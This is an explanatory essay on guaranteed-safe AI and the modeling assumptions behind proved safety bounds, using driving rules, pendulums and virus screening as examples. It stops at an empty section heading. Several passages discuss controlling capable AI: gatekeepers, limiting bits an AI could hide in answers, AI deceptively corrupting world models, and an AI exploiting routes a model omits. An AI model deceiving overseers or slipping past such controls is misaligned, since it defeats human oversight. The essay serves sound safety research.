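# Sound bounds on outcomes and the modeling assumptions they depend on

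## What a sound bound on outcomes is, and what it assumes

A sound bound on outcomes is a proved limit on what a system can bring about. Unlike a prediction, it rules out some outcomes without specifying which of the others will occur. For example, a proof that a train always stops before the buffers does not establish where along the platform it will stop.

Engineers prove bounds of this kind for aircraft controllers, driving rules and software, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building advanced AI systems around them. The proof is always about a mathematical model. It applies to the real system only if that system does nothing the model excludes, and people decide what the model excludes. Some researchers hold that bounding relieves experts of hard judgments about how the world works. Others reply that experts still make those judgments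 when they choose the model.

### World models, specifications and verifiers

A bound has three components, which Dalrymple and colleagues call the world model, the safety specification and the verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how a system's environment can change, including in response to the system's outputs. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, or of how probable a bad outcome may be. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification in every behavior the world model allows. For a car following another car, the world model might be equations of motion for the two vehicles, and the specification might require that they never touch. The verifier could be a proof-checking program or a mathematician working by hand.

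World models meant for bounding outcomes usually allow many futures from each starting point, rather than forecasting one. They often do this through nondeterminism, which means that at some steps the model lists several possible next moves without giving them probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment for human beings, whom nobody can model both accurately and legibly. The modeler writes down a set of behaviors that a person might show, and the verifier has to check the specification against each of them. For example, a model might say that the driver ahead may brake at any rate up to 8 m/s², without assuming how hard the driver will brake within that range, or how often.

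An over-approximation is a model that allows every behavior of the thing modeled, and usually more. Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* illustrates this with a drawing in which each possible run of a program is a curve and the erroneous states form a forbidden zone. Testing follows only some of the curves, so it can miss one that enters the zone. An over-approximation is a region that contains all the curves, so if the region does not touch the zone, no curve does.

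Because of the extra width, the region may overlap the zone at a place that no real curve reaches. The verifier then reports a danger that does not exist, which is a false alarm. If the modeler keeps widening the region, the bound eventually becomes vacuous, meaning it is so wide that it rules out nothing of practical interest.

### Soundness and completeness

The vocabulary for judging approximations of this kind comes from abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot presented internationally in 1977. *History of Abstract Interpretation* (Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2021) traces the theory to a French research report of September 1975 and reproduces an example from that report. In the example, a short program sets a counter j to 1 and adds 1 as long as j is at most 10, so j equals 11 when the program ends.

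The Cousots' method computes an interval that contains every value j could have, without running the program. The interval starts as [1, 1], and one pass through the loop extends it to [1, 2]. For some loops, following this growth step by step might never end, so the method replaces the interval with "1 or more", a step called widening. Combined with the condition for leaving the loop, this gives "11 or more" as the value of j at the end.

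The true value, 11, lies inside that range, so it is correct to conclude that j ends at 11 or above. The value of j also never exceeds 100, but this analysis cannot establish that and would raise a false alarm, because the range "11 or more" does not exclude 500.

Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation* defines an abstraction as sound if no conclusion drawn from it is wrong "relative to the program concrete semantics and specification". The concrete semantics is a formal description of everything the program can do when it runs. An unsound abstraction can pass a faulty program. An abstraction is complete if it also suffices to prove the specification whenever the program satisfies it, so an incomplete abstraction can reject a correct program.

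*Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) defines completeness more exactly. An abstraction is complete when computing with it gives the same result as running the full computation and then abstracting the result. In the example of the counter, abstracting the true final value gives the interval [11, 11], but the analysis gave "11 or more" because the widening lost precision. Giacobazzi and Ranzato list completeness among the contributions of the Cousots' 1979 paper, which followed their better-known 1977 paper.

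Soundness is much easier to get than completeness. A designer can make an analysis sound by ensuring that every step keeps all the possibilities. But no automatic tool that is sound and always finishes can be complete for all programs, because no algorithm can settle every nontrivial question about what programs do. Carpenter and Giacobazzi prove the stronger result that, for a nontrivial abstraction and a given starting condition that at least one input meets, no algorithm can even list exactly the programs on which the abstraction loses no precision. Sound automatic tools therefore raise false alarms on some programs, although Cousot notes that some tools used in industry produce few or none on particular families of programs.

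Soundness relates an abstract mathematical model to a more detailed one. Even the concrete semantics of a program is a model of what a processor does with it. Cousot therefore notes that model checking, an exhaustive search through a finite model, may be "sound on the model but unsound on the system". For Dalrymple and colleagues, too, a sound abstraction relates two models, and the coarse model must have a matching step for every step the fine-grained model can take. In one of their most ambitious proposals, the fine-grained model is fundamental physics. Calling a bound "sound" therefore has a definite meaning only if the speaker says what it is sound relative to.

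### From the model to the world

To draw a conclusion about the world from a proof about a model, let R be the set of behaviors the real system can show, M the set the world model allows, and U the set of behaviors that reach an unsafe state.

- Adequacy: R ⊆ M. Every real behavior is a behavior of the model.
- Verified premise: M ∩ U = ∅. No behavior of the model reaches an unsafe state.
- Conclusion: R ∩ U = ∅. The real system never reaches an unsafe state.

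The verifier shows that M and U do not overlap, using only the model and the specification. Because it has no access to R, it cannot establish adequacy, the claim that the real system does nothing the model excludes. Support for that claim has to come from measurement, physical theory, experience with similar systems, or an engineer's opinion. A bound is conditionally sound if it is guaranteed when the model is adequate but not when it is inadequate.

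Modelers over-approximate because enlarging M makes adequacy easier to believe, but they limit how much they enlarge it because a larger M also makes the verified premise harder to prove. If adequacy fails, the theorem about M is still true, and the real system may behave in ways M doesn't include without causing harm. But the proof no longer gives the user of the bound a reason to expect safety.

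When nobody can rule out the bad outcome, the argument can take a probabilistic form. The verifier replaces the set of behaviors with a set 𝒫 of probability distributions over behaviors, and proves that the probability of U is at most δ under every distribution in 𝒫. Adequacy becomes the claim that the distribution governing the real system belongs to 𝒫. If it does, the real probability of an unsafe outcome is at most δ. This form suits Knightian uncertainty, where no single distribution is justified, because the modeler only has to specify a set of distributions.

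The choice of set can greatly change the bound. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a vehicle with two independent ways of detecting an obstacle. Suppose each detector misses at most one obstacle in 1,000. If 𝒫 contains only distributions in which the two detectors fail independently, the probability that both miss is at most one in a million. If 𝒫 also contains distributions in which they fail together, in fog for example, the best available bound is one in 1,000. Both bounds are correct relative to their own sets, and the thousandfold difference comes entirely from the assumption about whether fog or another shared cause can make both detectors fail.

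The calculation can include doubt about the world model's adequacy. In another example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a policy provably meets its specification for n steps, and the world model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy should then meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 1,000 and n is 1,000, that lower bound is about 37%. No verifier supplies ε, which is an estimate of how far the model can be trusted.

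### The safe following distance

Driving offers an example small enough to work through by hand. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of driving rules with mathematical proofs. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, starts from the premise that absolute safety is impossible on a shared road. A car hemmed in on all sides on a highway can do nothing if the cars around it steer into it. Any proof of safety therefore has to assume something about other drivers, and RSS expresses those assumptions as numbers.

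The simplest rule concerns one car behind another in a single lane, both moving forward. The rear car is safe from hitting the front car if the gap between them is at least

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero, where the formula gives a negative number. The symbols are:

- d, the smallest safe gap, from the foremost point of the rear car to the rearmost point of the front car
- v and u, the speeds of the rear car and the front car at the moment the front car starts to brake
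- ρ, the response time, before the rear car starts to brake
- a, the greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time
- b, the braking rate that the rear car is sure to achieve after that
- B, the greatest braking rate of the front car.

The derivation assumes the worst case for everything left unspecified. The rear car might accelerate throughout the response time, covering up to vρ + aρ²/2 and reaching a speed of up to v + ρa. It then brakes at b and travels up to another (v + ρa)²/(2b) before it stops. The front car, braking as hard as it can, travels u²/(2B) before it stops. The initial gap must be at least the rear car's total distance minus the front car's.

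If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 15.4 m in the response time and 99.2 m under braking, about 115 m in all. The front car covers 56 m. The safe gap is the difference, about 58 m.

The calculation compares the places where the two cars come to rest, but they could collide earlier, while both are moving. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, covers this case by going through the ways the two speeds can change over time. As long as b is smaller than B, the distance between the cars is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, so checking those two moments is enough.

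This no longer holds if the rear car has the better brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found the problem when they examined RSS from outside Mobileye, in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. If both cars again start at 30 m/s, and the front car brakes at only 3 m/s² while the rear car brakes at 8 m/s², the formula gives a safe gap of zero because the rear car would stop well short of where the front car stops. But before it stops, the rear car gains about 1.65 m on the front car, so with a gap of zero they crash. Koopman and colleagues published an additional formula for such cases. In the original paper, the condition that b is less than B appears in the proof but not in the statement of the result, and Hasuo moved it into the list of assumptions.

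Anyone writing a machine-checked proof has to state it too. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, included it among the preconditions when they formalized the rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. Their model is nondeterministic in the sense described above. While the gap is safe, each car may choose any acceleration between its hardest braking and its strongest acceleration, and may choose again at the next decision. Once the gap is no longer safe, the rear car has to brake at b or harder. The proof relies on the fact that the point where the rear car could stop is never beyond the point where the front car could stop. It covers every sequence of choices the model allows, without forecasting what either driver will do. Strauss and Mitsch write that the remaining question after the proof includes whether the model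 represents real driving.

### Three kinds of assumption

For the following-distance rule, the model's adequacy consists of three assumptions. The parameter-range assumption is that real quantities, including starting conditions, stay within the model's stated limits. The dynamics assumption is that the real system changes in one of the ways the model's equations or rules permit. The state-space assumption is that the model's variables include everything that matters to the safety specification. Each can fail while the others hold. In all the cases below, the rear car starts 58 m behind at 30 m/s, exactly as the rule requires, and the proof stays valid.

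**Parameter ranges.** Suppose the rear car's brakes have overheated and deliver 3 m/s² instead of 5. The car now needs a gap of about 125 m. If it starts 58 m behind, it hits the front car, which has already stopped, at about 20 m/s. The equations describe this motion correctly, but one number in them was wrong. Koopman and colleagues list many reasons b can fall short, including wet brakes, cold tires and worn tread. The limit B can also fail, because owners fit better brakes and tires than the manufacturer did. The assumed starting conditions can be wrong too, for example if a sensor reads 58 m when the true gap is 50 m.

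The bound is very sensitive to these numbers. Hasuo quotes a different set of values from the RSS literature (a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s²), which give a safe gap of about 70 m at 30 m/s. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate safe gaps from 1.4 m, when the rear car has excellent brakes and the front car has poor ones, to 727 m, when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. The theorem holds for all of these values and doesn't determine which ones to use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the values to be set by regulation.

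The bound also assumes the model's dynamics, in which a car loses speed gradually, at a rate no greater than B. If the brakes work as assumed but the front car hits a wall at 30 m/s and stops instantly, its motion does not follow the model's equations for any finite braking rate. The front car travels no further, so the term u²/(2B) disappears and the rear car needs its entire stopping distance of about 115 m. With a gap of only 58 m, it hits the wreck at about 24 m/s. Hasuo explicitly rules out an event of this type, a front car struck by a comet, as physically possible but unrealistic.

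The rule also does not cover a front car that rolls backward. Koopman and colleagues describe how that might happen in a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The front car slides down one side and up the other, then slides back and meets the follower at the lowest point, even though the follower had left a large gap. RSS has a separate formula for cars moving toward each other, but the formula for following does not apply.

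The line between dynamics and parameter ranges depends partly on how the modeler wrote the model. Koopman and colleagues count a boulder that falls in front of the leading car as a breach of the limit on B, so they treat it as a matter of parameter range. A modeler could cover both the boulder and the wall by making B infinite. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this but reject it because the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would prevent normal traffic flow. They describe a larger B as making the model "more sound", but in abstract interpretation, soundness relative to a given model does not come in degrees. A larger B makes the model adequate for more real situations.

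**State space.** In the last case, cargo falls off a truck in the next lane and lands between the two cars. The rear car needs about 115 m to stop and the cargo is at most 58 m ahead, so the car hits it unless the driver can steer around it. The model contains only the two cars' positions and speeds and a few constants. Changing a range or an equation of motion for the cars would not add the cargo to the model, so someone has to think of it and add a variable for it.

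The theorem's conclusion may still be true. If the cargo stops the rear car, the rear car never touches the front car, so the specification "the two cars do not collide" holds even though one of them is wrecked. People on the road care about every kind of crash, but a specification can cover only what the model has variables for.

Some variables that the model omits still change the values of those it includes. Road grip has no term of its own and affects the model only through b and B. Koopman and colleagues give a cargo spill of slime eels as an example of grip that changes without warning. Such a spill would lower b, and an engineer who reads the record afterwards may well classify the drop as an out-of-range value. The proof doesn't determine whether to treat it that way or to add road surface to the model as a separate variable, so the modeler has to choose.

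## The case that bounding asks less of the modeler than predicting

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI accept that somebody has to choose the world model. They argue that the choice is easier for a bound than for a prediction, because the model only has to include what really happens among the behaviors it allows, without identifying which of them will happen.

### Accurate without being exact

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann (2025) gives the example of a model in which a temperature stays below 50, without specifying whether it will be 12 or 49. The model doesn't have to be exact to be accurate, as long as the real temperature stays below 50. Ammann calls such a model sound, which is the property called adequacy above.

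A double pendulum, in which one rod hangs from the end of another, shows how much easier bounding can be than predicting. Suppose each rod is light and 1 m long, with a 1 kg weight at its end, and the pendulum starts at rest with both rods horizontal. Its motion is chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting angles soon ruins any forecast of where the lower weight will be. But conservation of energy keeps that weight's speed below about 7.7 m/s for as long as the pendulum swings. Friction only removes energy, so this bound holds however much friction there is, while a forecaster would have to measure the friction. The bound assumes that nobody pushes the pendulum.

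A modeler who is unsure can also make the model larger. If R ⊆ M and M ⊆ M′, then R ⊆ M′, so enlarging an adequate model never makes it inadequate. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether the car in front can brake at up to 7 or up to 8 m/s². In the earlier example of two cars at 30 m/s, the safe gap is about 50 m if the limit is 7 and 58 m if it is 8. If the engineers use 8, their bound holds whichever of them is right, but the gap may be 8 m longer than necessary. Someone forecasting where the front car will stop would have to settle the disagreement or assign probabilities to the two figures. The engineers cannot keep enlarging the model forever, because the bound would eventually become vacuous.

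The same reasoning applies to starting conditions. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof about the world would need detailed and complete data about the world's initial state. Ammann replies that complete data matter only for precise predictions. The pendulum example supports this. Someone who knows that the pendulum starts from rest, but not at what angles, can assume the worst case, with both rods pointing straight up, and still show that the lower weight's speed never exceeds about 11 m/s.

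That worked because geometry supplies the complete list of starting angles. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that other lists are harder to obtain. They write that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, since that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Those facts have to come from data, and the modeler has to decide how wide a range the data justify.

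For human behavior, the modeler can list what people might do, as with the driver who may brake at any rate up to 8 m/s². Ammann also proposes a way to limit what a highly capable AI could hide in its answers. The AI would have to prove that its solution is correct and that no other solution is. It could then only give that answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. A looser rule would cap the number of bits. One commenter under the post interpreted this as a bound on human psychology: people are safe from any message shorter than N bits. That assumption requires no theory of persuasion, but somebody has to choose N, and the commenter added that nobody yet knows good values for it.

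Modelers can also ask less of a model by relying on it for a shorter time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. In the earlier example of a model that may go wrong at each step, cutting the period from 1,000 steps to 10 raises the guaranteed probability of safety from about 37% to 99%. But over a hundred consecutive periods, the guaranteed probability falls back to 37% unless whoever renews the guarantee uses new observations to correct the model.

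### The condition for a sound abstraction

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal condition for a coarse model to be a sound abstraction of a fine-grained one. It compares two ways of arriving at a coarse description of the next state:

- Let the fine-grained model take a step, then look up the coarse description of the result.
- Look up the coarse description of the current state, then let the coarse model take a step.

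The coarse model is a sound abstraction if every result of taking a step in the fine-grained model and then describing the new state coarsely is also a possible result of describing the starting state coarsely and then taking a step in the coarse model. In symbols, this condition is f∘a ⪯ a∘g, read from left to right, where f is a step of the fine-grained model, g is a step of the coarse model, and a links each fine-grained state to its coarse descriptions. Steps in the paper have probabilities, but the example below considers only which steps are possible.

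Suppose a machine part can be at 20, 40, 60 or 80 °C, and 80 °C is unsafe. Each minute, the fine-grained model allows these moves:

- from 20, stay at 20 or rise to 40
- from 40, fall to 20 or rise to 60
- from 60, fall to 40
- from 80, stay at 80.

The coarse model has three states: cool (20 or 40 °C), warm (60 °C) and hot (80 °C). A cool part may stay cool or become warm, a warm part becomes cool, and a hot part stays hot. Each fine-grained move has a coarse counterpart, so the condition holds. For example, the rise from 40 to 60 °C matches the move from cool to warm. Since no coarse move leads from cool or warm to hot, a part that starts at 60 °C or below never reaches 80 °C in either model.

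The proof is still valid even though the coarse model also allows a jump from 20 to 60 in one minute, which the fine-grained model rules out. The modeler did not need to know how often the part heats up, or even whether it is at 20 or 40. But if the modeler had left out the move from cool to warm, the condition would have failed, and a verifier using the coarse model would have wrongly concluded that a cool part stays cool.

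Checking the condition requires a fine-grained model. Suppose a fan cools the real part, and the part can go from 60 to 80 °C when the fan breaks. If the fine-grained model doesn't include fan failure, the coarse model is still a sound abstraction of it, but the real part can still overheat. Even proposals to start from fundamental physics depend on the fine-grained model in this way.

Ammann gives a practical example of leaving out detail, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, and the engineers replaced it with three extra springs. According to Ammann, this simulation was good enough to train a robot that could beat most human players. The robot is evidence that a coarse model can serve its purpose, but it is not an example of a sound bound, since Ammann notes that nobody certified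 how far the springs could depart from real rubber.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues place ways of building a world model on a scale, according to how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and in the way developers built the AI system. |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
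| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates probabilistic models of cause and effect. People test whether it gives enough weight to models that humans made, such as those in the scientific literature. |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic models of cause and effect, possibly made with the help of machine learning, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena, with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
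| 5 | None. The safety specification has to hold in every possible world. |

A developer may combine levels in one system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that Level 5 might suit a system's sensors, but they do not expect such rigor for social phenomena.

Higher levels do not always need less expert judgment. At Level 3, experts have to examine the whole model, which is more work than accepting a simulator at Level 1, and the extra safety comes from that work. Only Level 5 requires no assumptions about the system's surroundings, but it severely restricts what a specification can express. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It could prove, for example, that a chatbot never prints a certain password, but not that its advice never hurts anyone.

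For specifications about outcomes, their definition of a guaranteed-safe system requires a world model that covers all potential future effects relevant to the specification. The model should over-approximate those effects "if feasible". The modeler must therefore decide which effects are relevant, and the definition allows models that do not over-approximate them.

### The virus example

One application Dalrymple and colleagues propose is screening genetic sequences before a laboratory makes them. An AI system would verify that the risk of harm from a given sequence stays below a conservative limit, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

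Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years, and considers this far out of reach. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells.

Ammann agrees that nobody could predict how many times an infected person will cough. Guaranteeing that a virus will not infect people at all is a smaller task. It requires checking whether any of the virus's proteins could let it enter human cells, but not simulating a body. If none could, the virus cannot infect anyone.

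This would be easier than prediction for two reasons. First, instead of modeling a body over years, the modeler would answer many separate questions about a very small region, and none of the answers depends on a particular patient's health or immune system. Second, the test can err on the side of caution by allowing false alarms. Ammann notes that it would reject some helpful gene therapies, which also have to get into cells.

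Ammann's test depends on the assumption that harm requires a viral protein to open the way into a cell. Dickson had pointed out that a genetic sequence can cause harm by several routes. It might encode a new virus, or somebody might insert it directly into a cell's DNA with a gene-editing tool. The test covers infection by a virus, so a sequence that causes harm by another route could pass it. Making the test stricter, by treating even weak signs of cell entry as dangerous, would not catch such a sequence. Somebody has to know that the other route exists and add a check for it. The test's assumption about cell entry is a state-space assumption, like the assumption that no cargo will land between two cars.

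The biology may also be harder than Ammann's description suggests. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that proposals to prove sequences safe would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", partly because so much of the genetic material in the human body is still unidentified. The talk came before Ammann's reply and did not address the narrower test, but the doubt partly applies to that test too, which needs a complete list of the proteins on the surface of human cells and a reliable model of how each one interacts with a virus.

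Steve Omohundro, a co-author of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, described a different plan in a comment under Ammann's post. He and Max Tegmark had proposed DNA synthesis machines that provably make only sequences approved by a body such as a biosafety board. The proof would require no biology, because the board would make every judgment about which sequences are harmful.

### What the proponents claim

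The claim that bounding requires less of the modeler than predicting has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that bounding removes the need for expert judgment about how the world works. The weak version is that bounding needs less of this judgment and makes it explicit.

None of these proponents asserts the strong version. The boldest statement in this debate is in Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), which Dickson quotes as saying that physical, digital and social systems can be "precisely modeled as formal systems". This claim is about what people can model, and someone would still have to judge whether the models were right. A commenter on Dickson's post found the criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro partly fair, but objected that Dickson treats Dalrymple and colleagues' approach as essentially the same.

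Dalrymple and colleagues write that the designers' assumptions "may hold only part of the time". Ammann concedes that "a model of the world is never a perfect representation of the actual world". Ammann opposes leaving world modeling entirely to AI, because the AI's mistakes or deliberate deception could then enter the model. Instead, AI assistants would help human experts write models that people can audit.

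Dalrymple and Ammann take the same view in the documents behind the British research program Safeguarded AI. The program's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), requires teams of humans to audit the models, because every later guarantee depends on them. In a new version of the thesis, Ammann (2026) expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which Ammann calls "exactly the artifacts humans need to understand and audit carefully".

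The examples so far partly support the weak version. The pendulum's speed limit, the coarse model of the machine part and the test for cell entry all require fewer facts than a forecast would. But like a forecast, each depends on nothing outside the model pushing the pendulum, heating the part or carrying the harm.

The proponents are cautious about where the approach will work. Dalrymple wanted the first applications to be "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", meaning that scientists broadly understand the system and that small differences in its starting state do not come to dominate the outcome. The second condition is stricter than necessary, since a double pendulum fails it but still has a useful limit on its speed. The program therefore planned to begin with systems where prediction also has a reasonable chance of working. Ammann likewise recommends the approach for electrical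 grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

Commenting under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds found it frustrating that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they discuss importance. Hatfield-Dodds added that these arguments often come from different people. The complaint somewhat weakens the overall case, because the evidence that bounding is easy comes mostly from systems much simpler than the ones that motivate the proposal.

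### "Any strategy must rely on assumptions"

Critics also say that the world may be too complex for anyone to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that this objection applies to other approaches too, because any strategy "for creating safe AI systems must rely on some beliefs or assumptions". They say a world model makes those assumptions explicit.

This is a good answer to anyone who rejects bounds merely because they rest on assumptions, but it does not show that bounds need fewer or safer assumptions than the alternatives. Ammann claims only that it is "not immediately clear" that guaranteed-safe AI needs more assumptions, or more contentious ones, than other approaches.

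If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that other drivers might become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars, which would make the test results out of date. The proof of the safe following distance would still hold, as long as no driver ahead brakes harder than the assumed limit.

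The comparison favors testing when the danger is something like fallen cargo. A million miles of driving may well include some cargo on the road, so the test results can reflect that danger even if no engineer thought of it, while the proof covers only what the modeler wrote down. The two methods therefore depend on different assumptions, and one may reveal a danger that the other misses. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using both.

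The cargo example also limits the claim that a bound's assumptions are explicit. The model of the two cars includes explicit braking limits, so a regulator can challenge them. But the model also assumes that nothing will fall between the cars, simply because it has no variable for falling objects, and a reader has to notice that the variable is missing.

Dalrymple and colleagues have another reply to the worry about complexity. They argue that an AI system would have to carry out complicated plans reliably to seriously endanger humanity, so a world in which such a system is possible can also be modeled accurately enough. This shows at most that the dangerous system could have a good model of the parts of the world its plan relies on. The people guarding against it need a model that they can read and that covers every plan it might try.

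### How ARIA's program changed

Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds, is a large attempt to put these ideas into practice. Dalrymple, its first director, planned to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and allow only actions within agreed limits. The program was to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped this would help produce a global scientific consensus that the most advanced AI could be useful while operating only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Countries and companies might then agree to use it only inside such systems.

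The first revision of the thesis already let the program use not only sound bounds but also some estimates with a weaker guarantee, which are certain to become correct only as computation grows without limit.

The program made a larger change in November 2025, when it canceled the selection of a team to develop specialized AI for the gatekeeper. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The program would instead extend its mathematical tools, which had focused on controlling physical systems, to software, hardware and other areas. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA said its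 conviction in the program's vision was unchanged.

In May 2026, Ammann, by then the program's director, published the new thesis. Under it, the program moves £18 million from the canceled work to the tools and focuses first on cybersecurity applications. Energy, transport, medical devices and other physical systems are to follow as the tools mature. Ammann attributes the new direction to the pace of AI progress and the dimmer prospects for a timely international consensus on gatekeepers. The program now aims to make society more resilient instead of building that consensus.

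Neither reason for the change is that world models proved too hard to build, so the change is not evidence against the original claim about bounding. The list of systems that the program hopes to model has, if anything, grown, but the claim it will test first is narrower. A proof about a firewall needs a model of the software, its inputs and what an attacker can do, but no model of how electricity demand or a patient's body behaves. Success with firewalls would be valuable, and Ammann cites an encouraging precedent, a project of the US defense research agency DARPA whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. But that success would provide little evidence about whether experts can bound the behavior of a power grid or an epidemic with less knowledge than they need to predict it.

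Ammann suggests that verifying scientific models of the climate, epidemics and the economy, where causes are uncertain, may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still exclude something that the real system does.

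## The case that a proof about a model leaves the question about the world open

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI argue that no proof can close the gap between a model and the real system. Their argument has five steps:

1. A proof that a system is safe concerns a model.
2. A conclusion about the real system also requires adequacy, the claim that the real system does nothing the model excludes.
3. Adequacy is an empirical claim about all relevant behavior, including behavior that nobody has observed yet.
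4. No proof within the model can establish an empirical claim of that kind.
5. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the model is adequate.

The argument is older than the proposals for guaranteed-safe AI. Computer scientists and philosophers debated it in the 1980s, when research on proving programs correct had become well funded, and earth scientists took it up in the 1990s.

### Three claims called "sound"

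The word "sound" makes the argument harder to follow, because people in this debate use it for three different claims:

- A proof checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. Hatfield-Dodds uses the word in roughly this way when asking proponents to show "that your verification is sound".
- An abstract model is sound relative to a more detailed model if it contains everything the detailed model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues use the word this way when they define a sound abstraction.
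- Ammann calls a model sound if it contains everything the real system does. This is adequacy.

The claims about the checker and about the two models are mathematical. A checker is an algorithm, and a logician can prove that it never accepts an invalid proof. The two models are mathematical objects, so a modeler can prove that one contains the other, as in the earlier example of the machine part. But a claim that a model is adequate compares a mathematical object with a physical one, so nobody can derive it from definitions.

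Suppose the engineers in that example report that their bound is sound, and a manager concludes that the part will never overheat. The manager has mistaken conditional soundness for unconditional soundness. The bound is guaranteed only if the fine-grained model is adequate, and that model left out fan failure.

The way philosophers use "sound" may encourage the mistake. In logic, an argument is sound only if it is valid and its premises are true. By that standard, an argument that a real system is safe is sound only if the model is adequate, and the proof does not show that the model is adequate.

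Tegmark and Omohundro come close to dropping the condition that the model matches reality when they write that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what's provably impossible". A proof shows that something is impossible in a model. If the model leaves out a route that exists in reality, the AI may be able to use it.

### What a program proof compares

Smith (1985) made this case in *The Limits of Correctness*, presented at a symposium on accidental nuclear war. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the system's designers had not foreseen. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

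Nobody had proved the warning system's program correct, but Smith argued that a proof would probably not have revealed the problem. Programmers write both the program and its specification in terms of one model of the world, and the proof shows that these two descriptions agree. If the model leaves out the moon, both descriptions leave it out too. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Simulations have the same limitation, because their designers build them from the same kind of model. Model theory, a branch of logic, covers how descriptions relate to models, but Smith wrote that nobody had a theory of how models relate to the world.

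Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that deductive proof suits algorithms because they are logical structures. A program, however, makes a physical machine do things, and he held that people can know what a physical machine will do only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

Researchers had been proving programs correct for decades when Fetzer published his article. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, credits early proofs to Alan Turing, in 1948, and John von Neumann. Fetzer's article outraged many in the field. In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) called it "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They mainly objected that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since he cited no published claim that verification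 gives an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware.

In a reply printed with the letter, Fetzer distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is inconclusive. Fetzer also denied having called verification useless, explaining that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance.

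The two sides were therefore closer on the first premise than their tone suggests. Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against Fetzer, later wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". The blogger egdaylight quotes this remark and connects it with Smith's paper.

In *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) gives a counterexample to the claim that nobody can verify a real program. If the specification is true whatever happens, one step of logic proves that the program meets it, even on real hardware. In the notation used earlier, the set U of unsafe behaviors is empty, so R ∩ U is empty whatever the real system does. The counterexample works, but the bound is vacuous. It does not refute the first premise for specifications that rule out something the machine could physically do.

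### How much the model has to include

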